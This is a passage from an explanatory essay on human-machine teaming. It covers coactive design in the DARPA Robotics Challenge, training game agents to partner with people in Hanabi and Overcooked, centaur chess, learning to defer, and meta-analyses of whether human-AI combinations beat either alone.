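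Some of this help is essential, such as lifting one end of the sofa, and some is optional but useful, such as mentioning that the bottom step is wet. Johnson and colleagues call these hard and soft interdependence, and suspect that great teams differ from good ones mainly in how well they manage the soft kind. Help can also create new needs. A blind person with a guide dog can avoid obstacles, but now needs a way to tell the dog where to go.

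In Terrence Fong's work on remotely driven robots, published in 2001, a robot that was unsure whether it could drive past an obstacle sent the operator a picture and a yes-or-no question. If no answer came in time, the robot decided for itself. This could work only if the operator could see the obstacle, the robot reliably asked before going on, and the answer changed what the robot did.

### An interdependence table for opening a door

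To find such requirements, designers using the method break a task into steps. For each step they ask who can do it, who can help, and what the interface must therefore provide. Johnson and colleagues record the answers in a colour-coded table. The invented example below concerns a humanoid robot whose remote operator sees only what the robot's sensors send back, over a connection with a half-second delay.

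| Step | Robot alone | Operator's help | What the interface must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the handle | Cannot do it | Essential | A camera image and a marker to place on the handle |
| Keep balance while walking to the door | Reliable | None, because the delay is too long | No balance controls |
| Grasp the handle | Sometimes misses | Improves reliability | A preview of the hand's position and a way to adjust it |
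| Check the grip | Cannot do it | Essential | A view from the side and a command to try again |
| Open the door | Sometimes pushes when it should pull | Improves reliability | A preview of the movement and a way to change it |

The table helps a team decide where to spend its time. Nobody can help the robot balance, so the engineers must make its walking reliable. They can skip making it recognize handles automatically, because a person can spot a handle at a glance.

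Grasping is less clear-cut. If the robot succeeds 80% of the time and the operator can correct three-quarters of its misses, their combined success rate is 95%. But this depends on the next step, because an operator who cannot see the grip will not know when to correct it. A full table would also cover the reverse arrangement, in which the operator moves the hand and the robot helps, for example by showing which positions its arm can reach.

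### The Robotics Challenge

DARPA, the defence research agency that had helped fund Engelbart when it was called ARPA, held the Robotics Challenge to encourage the development of robots that could help after disasters. The first round, in 2013, took place in simulation, and 26 teams from eight countries qualified. Each team remotely operated a simulated humanoid called Atlas, which had to cross rough ground, drive a car, and connect a hose and turn on a valve. Each task had five versions, and teams had up to 30 minutes for each attempt.

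Johnson and several of his co-authors took part with the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC). Their robot could not recognise the hose, so the operator showed it where the hose was by dragging a virtual hose onto the real one in a three-dimensional model of the scene. If the robot's estimate of its own position drifted, the virtual hose moved away from the real one on the screen, and the operator could drag it back. The operator could also pose a virtual arm, which turned red if the real arm could not reach that position.

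The team learned the most from a shortcut in which it recorded the robot successfully grasping and lifting the hose, then replayed the recording as a script. The script often failed and gave the operator no chance to check the grip. Letting the operator approve each step was not enough, because a bad step still meant starting again. In the final version, the operator could preview, change, repeat or skip any step.

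In the competition's five hose runs, the operator used 50 of these scripts and let half of them run without intervening. Eight failed even with the operator's help. If failures are independent and a run needs ten scripts that each work 84% of the time, the chance that all ten work is about 17%. The team recovered from all eight failures because it could retry, adjust or use another method. The operator used the virtual arm for 99% of arm commands and controlled individual joints for the rest. Johnson and colleagues report that three of the five runs would have failed without the commands to individual joints.

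IHMC came first with 52 points out of 60, ahead of Worcester Polytechnic Institute with 39. DARPA had limited the teams' bandwidth to encourage autonomy, and IHMC had expected a penalty for relying on its operator. The penalty was small. IHMC scored 95 for saving bandwidth, and the best score among the top nine teams was 99.

This score measured the operator and robot together, unlike METR's tests of agents working alone. It doesn't isolate the effect of coactive design, because the other teams also had operators and IHMC had put a lot of work into its walking algorithm. Walking probably doesn't explain the whole result, though, since the Worcester team's robot fell 12 times, as often as IHMC's. There was also no comparison with the robot alone or with an operator controlling every movement, so the result doesn't establish synergy.

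The later rounds used real robots. IHMC came second in the trials, where, according to Johnson, it faced 16 other teams. In the 2015 finals, 23 teams had an hour to complete eight tasks, such as opening a door. According to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *DARPA Challenge Lessons Feed New Projects*, only three robots completed them all. South Korea's Team KAIST won and IHMC came second. *Team IHMC's Lessons Learned from the DARPA Robotics Challenge* (Johnson, Shrewsbury and colleagues, 2017) reports that the team placed first or second in all three phases. This record is stronger evidence for the team's method than one win, but it may reflect the team's general skill as much as its method.

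The team from Carnegie Mellon University, which came third, took a similar approach. Its leader, Tony Stentz, told The Robot Report that the robot and the human each do what they are good at. This sounds like the older practice of giving each task to whichever does it better, which Bainbridge had already called insufficient because it ignores how the two work together and how operators keep their skills. IHMC's hose runs are a good argument for some overlap between what the robot and the operator can do, since the operator rescued three of them using joint controls that were rarely needed.

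### When designers leave out the crew

Johnson and Vera make a broader case for the same approach, though they do not discuss the Robotics Challenge. They argue that AI needs "teaming intelligence", meaning the knowledge, skills and strategies for managing interdependence. In their view, machines need more of it as they become more capable, because they usually also become harder to use.

Johnson and Vera's main cautionary example is the US Navy's littoral combat ship, which the Navy expected to sail largely by itself. It needed about 55 sailors, a third of a frigate's crew, but they had to be more senior and train for 18 months instead of six. On these figures, each ship's crew needed about 990 sailor-months of training, the same as a frigate's. The ship could achieve only about a third of a frigate's mission goals, so it needed about three times as much training for the same output. Johnson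 and Vera blame designers who did not treat the crew as part of the system. Their explanation is plausible, but they admit they have no data on how much effort went into teaming.

NASA's planning software for its Mars rovers is a more successful example. Engineers entered hundreds of activities and constraints, pressed "Plan All", and received an optimal schedule for the day. But the software rearranged everything, which made the plan hard to check or change. The engineers nicknamed it "the blender" and nearly dropped it before the rovers landed. They asked for a way to pin activities in place. Specialists in human-computer interaction watched them work and decided that pinning would not solve the underlying problem, so they had the algorithm changed to move the engineers' activities as little as possible while still improving the plan. This made planning much faster, which changing the interface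 alone would not have done, and NASA used the system on later missions.

Another of Johnson and Vera's examples is now out of date. They thought it significant that Tesla, which designed for an active driver, had been selling cars for years while Google's Waymo, which aimed to remove the driver, had no commercial product. Waymo now sells driverless taxi rides in several US cities, so designing for teamwork is not the only way to make a useful product. However, Waymo's cars can send questions to remote staff about confusing situations, much as Fong's robot did.

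### Teaming in defence research

Joint work with operators matters particularly to defence researchers because US policy requires commanders to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. According to the National Academies committee, the common assumption that people and AI together will outperform either alone holds only if people can understand and predict the AI, trust it to the right degree, make accurate decisions based on its output, and control it in time. These conditions are the committee's judgements, not the result of a single test. The first and last closely match the three properties in coactive design.

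The committee expected AI to be most useful, and least likely to leave people unaware of what is happening, when it combines information from many sources to help them understand a situation. It was most worried about systems that carry out a whole function, from gathering data to acting on it. Making such a system more transparent helps only once the operator is looking at it, so the committee called for research on how to draw attention to unusual events and quickly rebuild the operator's understanding. It also found few engineering methods for analysing how people and machines should interact, and listed Johnson and colleagues' later work on interdependence as one of the promising efforts.

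The machine also needs to understand the people it works with. Johnson and Vera consider today's systems poor at this, and DARPA made it the focus of its Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST) programme. ASIST researchers had people run simulated search-and-rescue missions in Minecraft while software tried to infer what they knew and intended. In later studies, the software also advised the teams. Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft assistant had to infer the plan of a house, but an adviser to a team also has to work out which member lacks a piece of information and whether it is worth interrupting them.

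### Tool or teammate

Shneiderman, who wants computers to remain tools, objects to calling any of these machines teammates. The National Academies quotes his worry that the image of a perfect teammate will mislead and disappoint users. In Issues in Science and Technology, he proposes "supertools" and "active appliances" instead. As in his debate with Maes, he argues that people need control because they are responsible for the outcome. For older people, he would rather build a small dishwasher that sits beside the dinner table than a robot that takes away the plates, because people who load the dishwasher themselves stay more capable.

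In the Communications of the ACM article *Can AI Make the Team?*, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni says that calling AI a "partner" encourages people to treat it as human. He thinks they should treat its answers as input to consider carefully. He says AI has too much influence on criminal sentencing, while doctors dismiss its advice too often.

The National Academies committee replied that a team is defined by what its members do. A map is not a team member, because it has no actions to coordinate with those of the soldier who relies on it. An AI system can be one if it has some autonomy and its work and the other members' work are interdependent. Team members need not be human, since armed forces have long worked with animals. They also need not have equal authority, and the committee noted general agreement that a person should be in charge. It conceded that the AI of 2022 fell well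 short of being an effective teammate, but thought the idea gave designers a useful goal.

In practice, the two sides often favour the same designs. Shneiderman cites the control rooms for NASA's Mars rovers as a model for future tools, while Johnson and Vera cite the rovers' planning software as a success for teaming. The engineers could direct the software and follow what it had done, which satisfies both sides.

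The name may still affect how people use a system. People who think of a machine as a teammate may expect it to notice when they are in trouble, as a colleague would, and may check its work less often. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same system under different names and counting how many of its errors each group catches. If the group told that the system was a "teammate" missed more errors, Shneiderman would be right about what to tell users, but designers could still use an interdependence table to decide what to build.

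## Game-playing agents with human partners

IHMC designed its robot's controls around its operator, but most game-playing agents play with people only after training. They learn by self-play, in which an agent plays with or against copies of itself. This has produced superhuman opponents in games such as chess and Go, but it often produces poor partners for people.

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two small games to explain why an agent that is wrong about how people play can still beat them but does badly when it needs their help. In the competitive game, the agent plans for its opponent's best reply and picks a move that guarantees 3 points. If the opponent blunders, the agent gets 7. In the cooperative game, the agent picks a move that earns 8 points if its partner replies correctly. If the partner blunders,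 the team gets 1 point, the worst possible result.

### The lever game

Cooperation can also fail when nobody makes a mistake. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two players who cannot communicate each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, they get its reward, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine of the levers carry a reward of 1 and the other carries a reward of 0.9.

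Two copies of an agent trained by self-play soon settle on one of the nine levers that pay 1, and earn 1 every time. Chance during training determines which one. A second agent, trained separately, also settles on one of the nine, but it matches the first agent's choice only one time in nine, so the two earn 0.11 on average. Partners who haven't trained together do best with the odd lever, which pays 0.9, because it is the only one they can both single out. It would still be their best choice if it paid 0.2. Agents trained by self-play don't choose it even at 0.9, because two copies can earn 1 with another lever.

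Hu and colleagues' alternative, other-play, trains an agent with a copy of itself whose labels have been shuffled. If J is the expected score and π is the agent's strategy, self-play maximises J(π, π). Other-play maximises:

average over φ of J(π, φ(π))

Here φ is any relabelling that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged. If π is "pull lever 3", the relabelled copy is equally likely to pull any of the nine, so the strategy's expected reward is 1/9. Relabelling never changes the odd lever, so choosing it gives a reward of 0.9.

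Real people can use additional clues to coordinate. Two players might both choose the first lever in the row, just as friends who lose each other in a city might head for the same landmark. Other-play is designed to ignore such clues.

### Secret conventions in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, for up to 25 points. In the two-player version, each player sees the partner's cards but not their own. They can communicate only through a limited number of hints, each identifying all the partner's cards of one colour or number. The game ends after three wrongly played cards.

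In the cooperative card game Hanabi, agents trained by self-play invent codes for the hints they give each other. In one pair of separately trained agents, the first used a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", but the second took it to mean "play your second card". Such agents scored about 24 out of 25 with copies of themselves and 2.5 with each other. When Hu and colleagues added other-play, which shuffles the colours during training, the score between separately trained agents rose to 15.3.

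Twenty members of a board-game club each played one game with a self-play agent and one with an other-play agent. Both agents had also been trained to predict which cards were playable, and this training alone makes separately trained agents more compatible.

| Partner | Self-play agent's average score | Other-play agent's average score |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 24.0 | 24.1 |
| A separately trained agent of the same kind | 21.0 | 22.1 |
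| A person | 9.2 | 15.8 |

The two agents' scores differ by about one point when they play with unfamiliar agents of their own kind, but by more than six when they play with people. Hu and colleagues regard the test with unfamiliar agents as an easy first check, and these results show that passing it does not guarantee good play with people. For rough comparison, *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports an average score of 17 for pairs of people on an online Hanabi site.

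Other-play prevents only codes that depend on a particular colour. One agent trained with it still used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

### A model of people in Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues tried to solve the problem by training an agent with a model of a person. They used a simplified version of Overcooked, in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it in a dish for 20 points. They designed five kitchens, including one where the cooks easily get in each other's way and one where neither can make and serve a soup alone.

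The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and used half of the recordings to train a network to predict what a person would do next, a method called behavioural cloning. A second clone, trained on the other half, stood in for people in tests. The researchers compared an agent that had practised with the first clone, an agent trained by self-play, and an agent from a population that had learned together. The self-play and population agents did very well with agents like themselves but far worse with the test clone. The agent that had practised with the first clone did much better with the test clone than they did.

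Sixty people then played in all five kitchens, each with one of the three agents. The clone-trained agent scored highest in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of the other two agents in the rest. Its overall advantage was statistically significant. In some cases, people playing with it also scored significantly higher than pairs of people did.

In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent used only the top one, so it stood waiting for the person to serve the soup in it while the person filled the other pot. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it usually kept trying to go the same way round, colliding with people until they gave way. The clone-trained agent used both pots and could lead or follow.

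The agent trained with a clone of human play had a smaller advantage over self-play agents when partnered with people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learned the agents' habits and worked around them, which a clone cannot do. This would have helped the self-play agents most, because they had the most awkward habits.

The clone's play was also more random than a trained agent's, so practising with it may have helped simply by exposing the agent to more situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely but did not rule it out. They suggested training one agent in many kitchens, which might force it to learn more general ways of coordinating.

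### Training with varied partners

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) varied the agent's training partners. They first trained 32 agents separately by self-play and saved each one at three points: before training, halfway to its final score, and at the end. A new agent then practised with all 96 saved versions, which no longer learned, so the new agent had to adapt to them.

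The separately trained agents develop different habits, and their earlier versions play badly in various ways. The new agent learns to respond to whatever its partner is doing rather than learning what a typical person does, so it doesn't need recordings of people. A person's play only has to fall roughly within the range the agent has practised on.

In a study with 114 people, the new agent scored significantly higher than agents trained by self-play, in a population, or with a human clone, and people preferred it to all three. Training with unskilled partners mattered most. When Strouse and colleagues left out the earlier, less skilled versions of the partners, the average number of soups delivered fell from 10.6 to 4.7 with a human clone and from 8.6 to 1.0 with an untrained partner. People in the study spent much of their time standing still, which a fully trained self-play partner seldom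 does.

The comparison with the clone-trained agent is not fully conclusive, because more recordings might have narrowed the gap. The agent's clone learned from half of five recorded games per kitchen, about a third as many as Carroll and colleagues used.

Practice partners can also differ in their habits but share the same goal. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who wants to make only tomato soup. An agent trained by Strouse and colleagues' method ignored this and added onions, which made the soup worthless. All its practice partners had been trying to maximise the same score. The paper proposes including partners with other preferences, even ones that lower the score.

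Other researchers have deliberately trained agents with partners that follow different conventions. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played with four agents in one kitchen layout. Only the agent trained this way scored higher on average with people than an expert human partner had, and the difference was barely significant.

Most of this work trained and tested agents in the same kitchens. In 2025 Kunal Jha and colleagues tried something like Carroll and colleagues' suggestion and found that self-play across many computer-generated kitchens made an agent a better partner for people. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, combined varied kitchens with varied partners. Their agent also learned to predict the game's next state, which requires some anticipation of the partner's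 next move.

Zhang and colleagues tested the agent with 73 people in two kitchens it had not trained in. It scored significantly higher than five other agents, although four of them had trained in those kitchens. People also rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating. When it played with other agents, it adjusted to their skill. With a good partner, it put its onion in the nearest pot, but with a poor one, it tended to use the onion to complete a soup in the other pot so that at least one soup would get cooked.

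### Similar scores, different opinions

People's opinions of an AI partner don't always match how well they score with it. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had 29 people play three games with Hu and colleagues' other-play agent and three with SmartBot, whose hand-written rules follow common human conventions. They did not tell the participants which was which. The scores did not differ significantly, but participants strongly preferred SmartBot. They also trusted it more, found it easier to understand, and thought it was the better player.

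The three participants who reached 24 points in a game with the other-play agent all gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference. One of them had scored 70 points over three games with the other-play agent and 35 with SmartBot. Experienced players rated the other-play agent much lower than novices did, while both groups rated SmartBot about the same. Experts probably rely on familiar conventions, so a partner that ignores them is more frustrating. After the other-play agent failed to act on several hints, one participant complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away". Some participants reported a low mental workload with it because they had stopped trying to cooperate.

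Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, followed this up with 241 people and eight kinds of agent. Excluding an agent that moved at random, the correlation between the score with people and the teamwork rating was 0.20, so the score accounted for only about 4% of the variation in ratings. Obvious mistakes seemed to affect ratings more than their rarity would suggest. An increase of half a percentage point in how often an agent discarded a card it knew to be playable went with a rating about 4.5 points lower on a 35-point scale. But the comparison included only seven agents, so other differences between them could explain this.

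The larger study also weakens the case that people dislike learned partners in general. Some of the highest ratings went to agents trained by off-belief learning, which at its simplest level teaches them to take hints literally. SmartBot and the other-play agent got similar ratings this time, unlike in 2021, possibly because the participants were less experienced. Two-thirds of the 2021 participants considered themselves experienced players, and the novices in that study rated the two agents about equally.

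A team's score does not show how much of the adapting the person had to do. In an experiment with the cooking game Overcooked in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), human-agent teams scored about the same throughout, but people increasingly delivered the soups and left the onions to the agent. A team may also score well with a skilled agent doing most of the work. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) therefore uses kitchens where players cannot do well by following separate routines.

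Researchers need to measure both scores and people's opinions of their partners. If only the score matters, letting the participant who scored 70 points with one partner and 35 with another choose between them would have halved the result. But if people can refuse to work with an agent, a high score in a short experiment is of little use. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) presents questionnaires for measuring these opinions, developed partly from a study in which 94 people played Hanabi with a person and with two kinds of agent.

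### Simulated partners and real ones

Methods that do better with simulated partners have usually done better with people too. This was true in the Overcooked studies by Carroll, Strouse and Zhang, although the advantage of Carroll's method was smaller with people. It was also true in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), in which 40 people played Overcooked, but agents generally scored lower with people than with other agents.

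Hanabi gives more reason for caution. The self-play agent that averaged 21 with unfamiliar agents averaged 9 with people. In the 2025 study, an agent's average score with various unrelated agents was not significantly related to people's ratings of its teamwork.

Simulated partners may predict results with people less well than their record suggests, because researchers often use them to decide which agents to test with people. An agent that does badly with a clone trained on human play may never get a human trial, even if it would do well with people. Human trials are expensive, and according to *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026), researchers increasingly use clones instead. Clones are useful for rejecting agents that cannot cope with ordinary human play, but a fixed clone cannot show how people will adapt to an agent or whether they will give up on it.

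Small language models may be poor stand-ins for human partners, even though they have learned from a great deal of human writing. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) tested small, openly available models in a repeated game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. People cooperated much more when they kept the same partner than when partners changed. Most of the models either cooperated a lot in both cases or cooperated more when partners changed. Larger models may do better, but researchers would need to check them against people before relying on them.

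There is less evidence about language models as partners in such games. *CollabBench* (2026) calls their collaboration with varied partners in games "largely unexplored". In *Cooperate to Compete* (2026), 40 people played 82 games of conquest, each against three language-model players with whom they could negotiate, but the players were rivals who sometimes cooperated and did not share a score. A language model could have an advantage over a self-play agent because it may know which lever or landmark people tend to choose. Researchers could test whether that helps by having people play Hanabi with a language model and with an off-belief agent, then comparing the scores and the ratings.

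## Whether people and machines together beat the better of the two

Chess is a better test of synergy than Hanabi, where synergy means that a person and a program together play better than the stronger of the two would alone. Either one can play chess without a teammate, so researchers can compare the pair with each member. Hanabi can't be played alone, so researchers can only compare one team with another.

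### Advanced chess

Garry Kasparov introduced "advanced chess" in León, Spain, in 1998, a year after losing a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue. Each player had a PC running the chess software of his choice. In an essay quoted in *On the rapid proliferation of powerful chess software* (2010), Kasparov wrote that he hoped this would produce the highest level of chess ever played. A month earlier he had beaten his opponent, Veselin Topalov, 4–0 at rapid chess without computers. With computers they drew 3–3. In a passage quoted by Teeming Multitudes (2010), Kasparov explained that the machines prevented tactical blunders, which removed his advantage in calculation. The computers evidently helped Topalov more, but no program played alone, so the match could not show whether a player and a program together were stronger than the better of the two.

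In 2005 the website Playchess.com held a "freestyle" tournament for any combination of people and computers. The prize money attracted groups of strong grandmasters working with several computers at once, according to Kasparov's essay, excerpted in Laboratorium's *Passages to Ponder, Chess Edition* (2010). Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won with three ordinary computers. Kasparov credited their skill in directing the machines and concluded that a good method of working could make up for weaker play, though one tournament is limited evidence for that.

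The computer scientist Kenneth Regan made a larger comparison in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (University at Buffalo). He used Stockfish 4, a chess program from 2013, to grade 850 performances by freestyle teams and 849 by programs playing alone, all from 2005 to 2008. Ranked by how often they chose Stockfish's preferred move, teams took 42 of the top 50 places, when about 25 would be expected if the two groups were equally good. Ranked by the average size of their errors, teams took slightly less than half of the top places. Many of the programs that did well on errors had longer time limits than the teams, which put the teams at a disadvantage, but a team could also run several computers at once. People were probably still adding something in 2008, though these figures don't prove it.

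Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013) reports a view from an online chess forum that people no longer improved on a chess program's play at 90 minutes a game, because they had too little time to find better moves and could easily introduce mistakes. On the same view, people still helped when they had a day for each move.

If people and machines together beat the better of the two, the human contribution should have lasted longest in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use programs. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, an article by a veteran player, reports that Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with 12 more wins than losses. According to the forum thread *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, only the last-placed player won or lost more than two games in the 32nd championship, which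 ended in October 2022. The winner therefore had at most two more wins than losses.

The players may all have been relaying moves from similar programs. Or perhaps good play by both sides leads to a draw, and then a person's contribution would rarely affect the result. Draws have also become more common in world championship matches, which are played without computer help. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) reports that 75% of games in the 1886 match had a winner, compared with less than 25% of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five matches. *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess* suggests, with low confidence, that people still help by telling the program which openings to analyse deeply.

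This evidence suggests that people stopped adding much to chess programs' play in games at ordinary speeds between about 2008 and 2013, and that by 2022 their contribution was hard to detect even in correspondence chess. A clean test would compare an expert using a program with the same program alone, given equal hardware and time, and would start games from unbalanced positions so that fewer were drawn.

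In freestyle chess, the person's main job was often to decide which program to follow when two recommended different moves. According to Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024), a program now makes that choice too.

### Advice with explanations

In most experiments on AI advice, people choose between the AI's judgement and their own. Many researchers expected people to choose better if the AI explained its answers. Early studies seemed to support this, but in those studies the AI alone was more accurate than people were, even when they had its advice. People could therefore improve just by agreeing with it more often.

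Gagan Bansal and colleagues removed this advantage in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) by using AI that was about as accurate as the participants. Participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, and answered logic questions from a law-school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, such as the words in a review that had influenced the answer. People with AI did better than either alone, but explanations did not increase this synergy. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

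An explanation that makes a person accept more of an AI's answers can improve her results without making her any better at telling when the AI is wrong. Suppose she and the AI disagree on 32 yes-or-no questions and each is right on 16. If the explanation makes her accept 20% more of the AI's answers, right and wrong alike, she gains 3.2 correct answers and loses 3.2. If they instead disagree on 34 questions and the AI is right on 27, the same explanation gains her 5.4 correct answers and loses her 1.4.

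### Learning to defer

Designers can also leave the choice to the program. In learning to defer, a model answers some cases itself and hands over those it expects the person to judge better. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, trace the approach to work by David Madras and colleagues. For a case x, the model hands over if:

P(person right | x) − c > P(model right | x)

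Here c is the penalty for using the person's time, measured on the same scale as the chance of a correct answer. The model has to estimate the person's accuracy as well as its own. The invented example below sets c to zero and shows why the model's confidence in its own answer is not enough.

| Type of scan | Number | Model's accuracy | Doctor's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 60 | 95% | 85% |
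| Blurred | 20 | 60% | 50% |
| Rare disease | 20 | 70% | 90% |

The model alone gets 83 of the 100 scans right, and the doctor alone gets 79. The model is least confident about the blurred scans, but the doctor is even worse at those, so handing them to the doctor reduces the total to 81. Handing the doctor the scans of rare diseases instead raises it to 87.

To learn when to defer to the doctor, the model needs a record of the doctor's answers as well as the correct ones. Designers can then train the model and the rule for handing over cases together, so that the model gets better at the cases it will keep. Finding the best combination is computationally infeasible in general, so designers have to use approximations. The estimates of the doctor's accuracy also go out of date if the doctor improves or another doctor takes over. Because only one of the two gives the final answer, deferral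 can't produce an answer that they would reach only by discussing the case.

### Two meta-analyses

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments. Experiments measure performance in different units, so the two main meta-analyses on this question convert each result to Hedges' g:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s

M₁ and M₂ are the average scores of the two groups, and s is the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary within the groups. J corrects for small samples and is roughly 1 − 3/(4N − 9) for N participants in total. If people average 70 points alone and 76.4 with AI, and the standard deviation is 10, the difference is 0.64 standard deviations. With 40 participants, J is 0.98, so g is about 0.63. If the scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.64 means that the average person with AI does better than about 74% of people without it.

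In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (augmentation, g = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (no synergy, g = −0.23).

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI did better, the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). One team of researchers had found both results with the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the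 AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

The type of task made a significant difference, but explanations and statements of the AI's confidence did not. The combination did worse than the better of the two alone when people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27), but not when they created something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19, not significantly different from zero). Vaccaro and colleagues therefore thought generative AI for creative tasks was a promising place to look for synergy.

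Their successor study, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers only generative AI and is largely automated. AI agents search for papers, decide which ones qualify and extract the numbers, and they repeat this as new papers appear. By late October it included 1,955 effects from 420 papers. Combinations beat people alone by about as much as before (g = 0.53) but did worse than the better of the two (g = −0.35, or −0.20 without the outlying experiments). The 2024 figure is within the new estimate's margin of error, so this doesn't show that combinations are getting worse, but on average generative AI has not produced the hoped-for synergy.

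Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This fits the case for learning to defer. The 2024 analysis pointed the same way, though only three of its experiments assigned the parts in advance. The evidence is only suggestive, because the search for such patterns was exploratory. The p-value for synergy was 0.031, and researchers who test 20 irrelevant features should expect about one p-value below 0.05 by chance. Experiments that divide the work may also differ from the rest in other ways.

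The estimate for synergy also relies on only 171 of the 1,955 effects, from 54 experiments, because the rest lack a measurement of the AI alone. Researchers who take this measurement may choose different tasks from those who don't. The checks on the agents were small too. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 30 papers at each stage, and so did an AI agent from a different model family. That agent agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% on full papers, and found no wrong figures in its sample.

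Because the analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, many of its experiments probably used models much less capable than current ones. Better models should make augmentation easier because their advice is more useful. But if the 2024 pattern holds, they will make synergy rarer on this kind of task, because the AI will more often be stronger than the person.

This is not always a reason to remove the person. The law may require a human decision, or the AI may pursue the wrong aim. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) add that synergy measures only relative accuracy. Two poor judges can achieve it by being slightly more accurate together than the better one is alone, and a pair can improve on average while making more mistakes about a particular group of patients. A doctor also cannot use synergy to decide whether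 to trust the AI or her own judgment about the patient in front of her, because researchers can calculate it only once they know the right answers.

### Shared errors and misplaced trust

A person can improve on an AI only where the AI is wrong and she is right. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, give a formula for how often both are wrong:

P(both wrong) = e₁e₂ + ρ √[e₁(1 − e₁) e₂(1 − e₂)]

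Here e₁ and e₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the two always go wrong together. The table applies the formula to yes-or-no questions that the person and the AI each get right 80% of the time. When they disagree, one of them must be right. The last three columns show the pair's accuracy if it picks the right answer in half, three-quarters or all of the disagreements.

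| ρ | Both right | Disagree | Both wrong | Picks half | Picks three-quarters | Picks all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 32% | 4% | 80% | 88% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 16% | 12% | 80% | 84% | 88% |
| 0.8 | 76.8% | 6.4% | 16.8% | 80% | 81.6% | 83.2% |

As a person's and a machine's errors become more alike, the two disagree less often, so a good judge of which to trust has fewer chances to correct a mistake. If the judge does no better than chance, combining their answers brings no gain even when their errors are independent.

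The task is harder if one party is much stronger. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and the person 70%, with independent errors. They disagree on 34 of every 100 questions, and the AI is right on 27 of those. If the person picks the right answer in three-quarters of disagreements, the pair is now right 88.5% of the time, which is worse than the AI alone. To beat the AI, the person has to pick correctly in more than 79% of disagreements. This would explain why synergy was rare when the AI was stronger, even if people judged its answers equally well in both cases.

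Guo and colleagues argue that when the errors of a person and an AI are correlated above a certain threshold, no rule that combines only their answers and confidence can beat the better of the two. In their model, when errors are highly correlated, the two disagree mostly on cases where both are close to guessing. They tested this on 4,000 human-AI pairs that had labelled the same images. Combining answers raised accuracy by 4.2% on average in pairs below the threshold and by an insignificant 0.3% in pairs above it. The gains were also larger when one member's confidence predicted its errors much better than the other's did.

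Their formula for the threshold is accurate only if both parties are barely better than chance, and their description of what happens at higher accuracy contradicts it. The general lesson is therefore safer to rely on than the exact number. Their limits also do not apply when a person and an AI discuss a problem and reach an answer that neither had at first.

Campagner and colleagues derive two simpler conditions. A person beats the AI only if she is right in more than half of the cases where she overrules it, because each wrong overruling cancels out a correct one. Likewise, she beats her own unaided score only if the AI is right in more than half of the cases where she switches to its answer. Both conditions assume that she keeps her answer whenever the AI agrees with it.

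They applied this to seven clinical studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then made a final decision. Only three of the seven showed synergy. The table compares one study that showed no synergy with one that did. Its last row, calculated from their counts, gives the accuracy of someone who always knew whether to believe the clinician's first diagnosis or the AI's.

| | Knee scans | Bowel endoscopy |
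|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 76% | 77% |
| AI alone | 80% | 73% |
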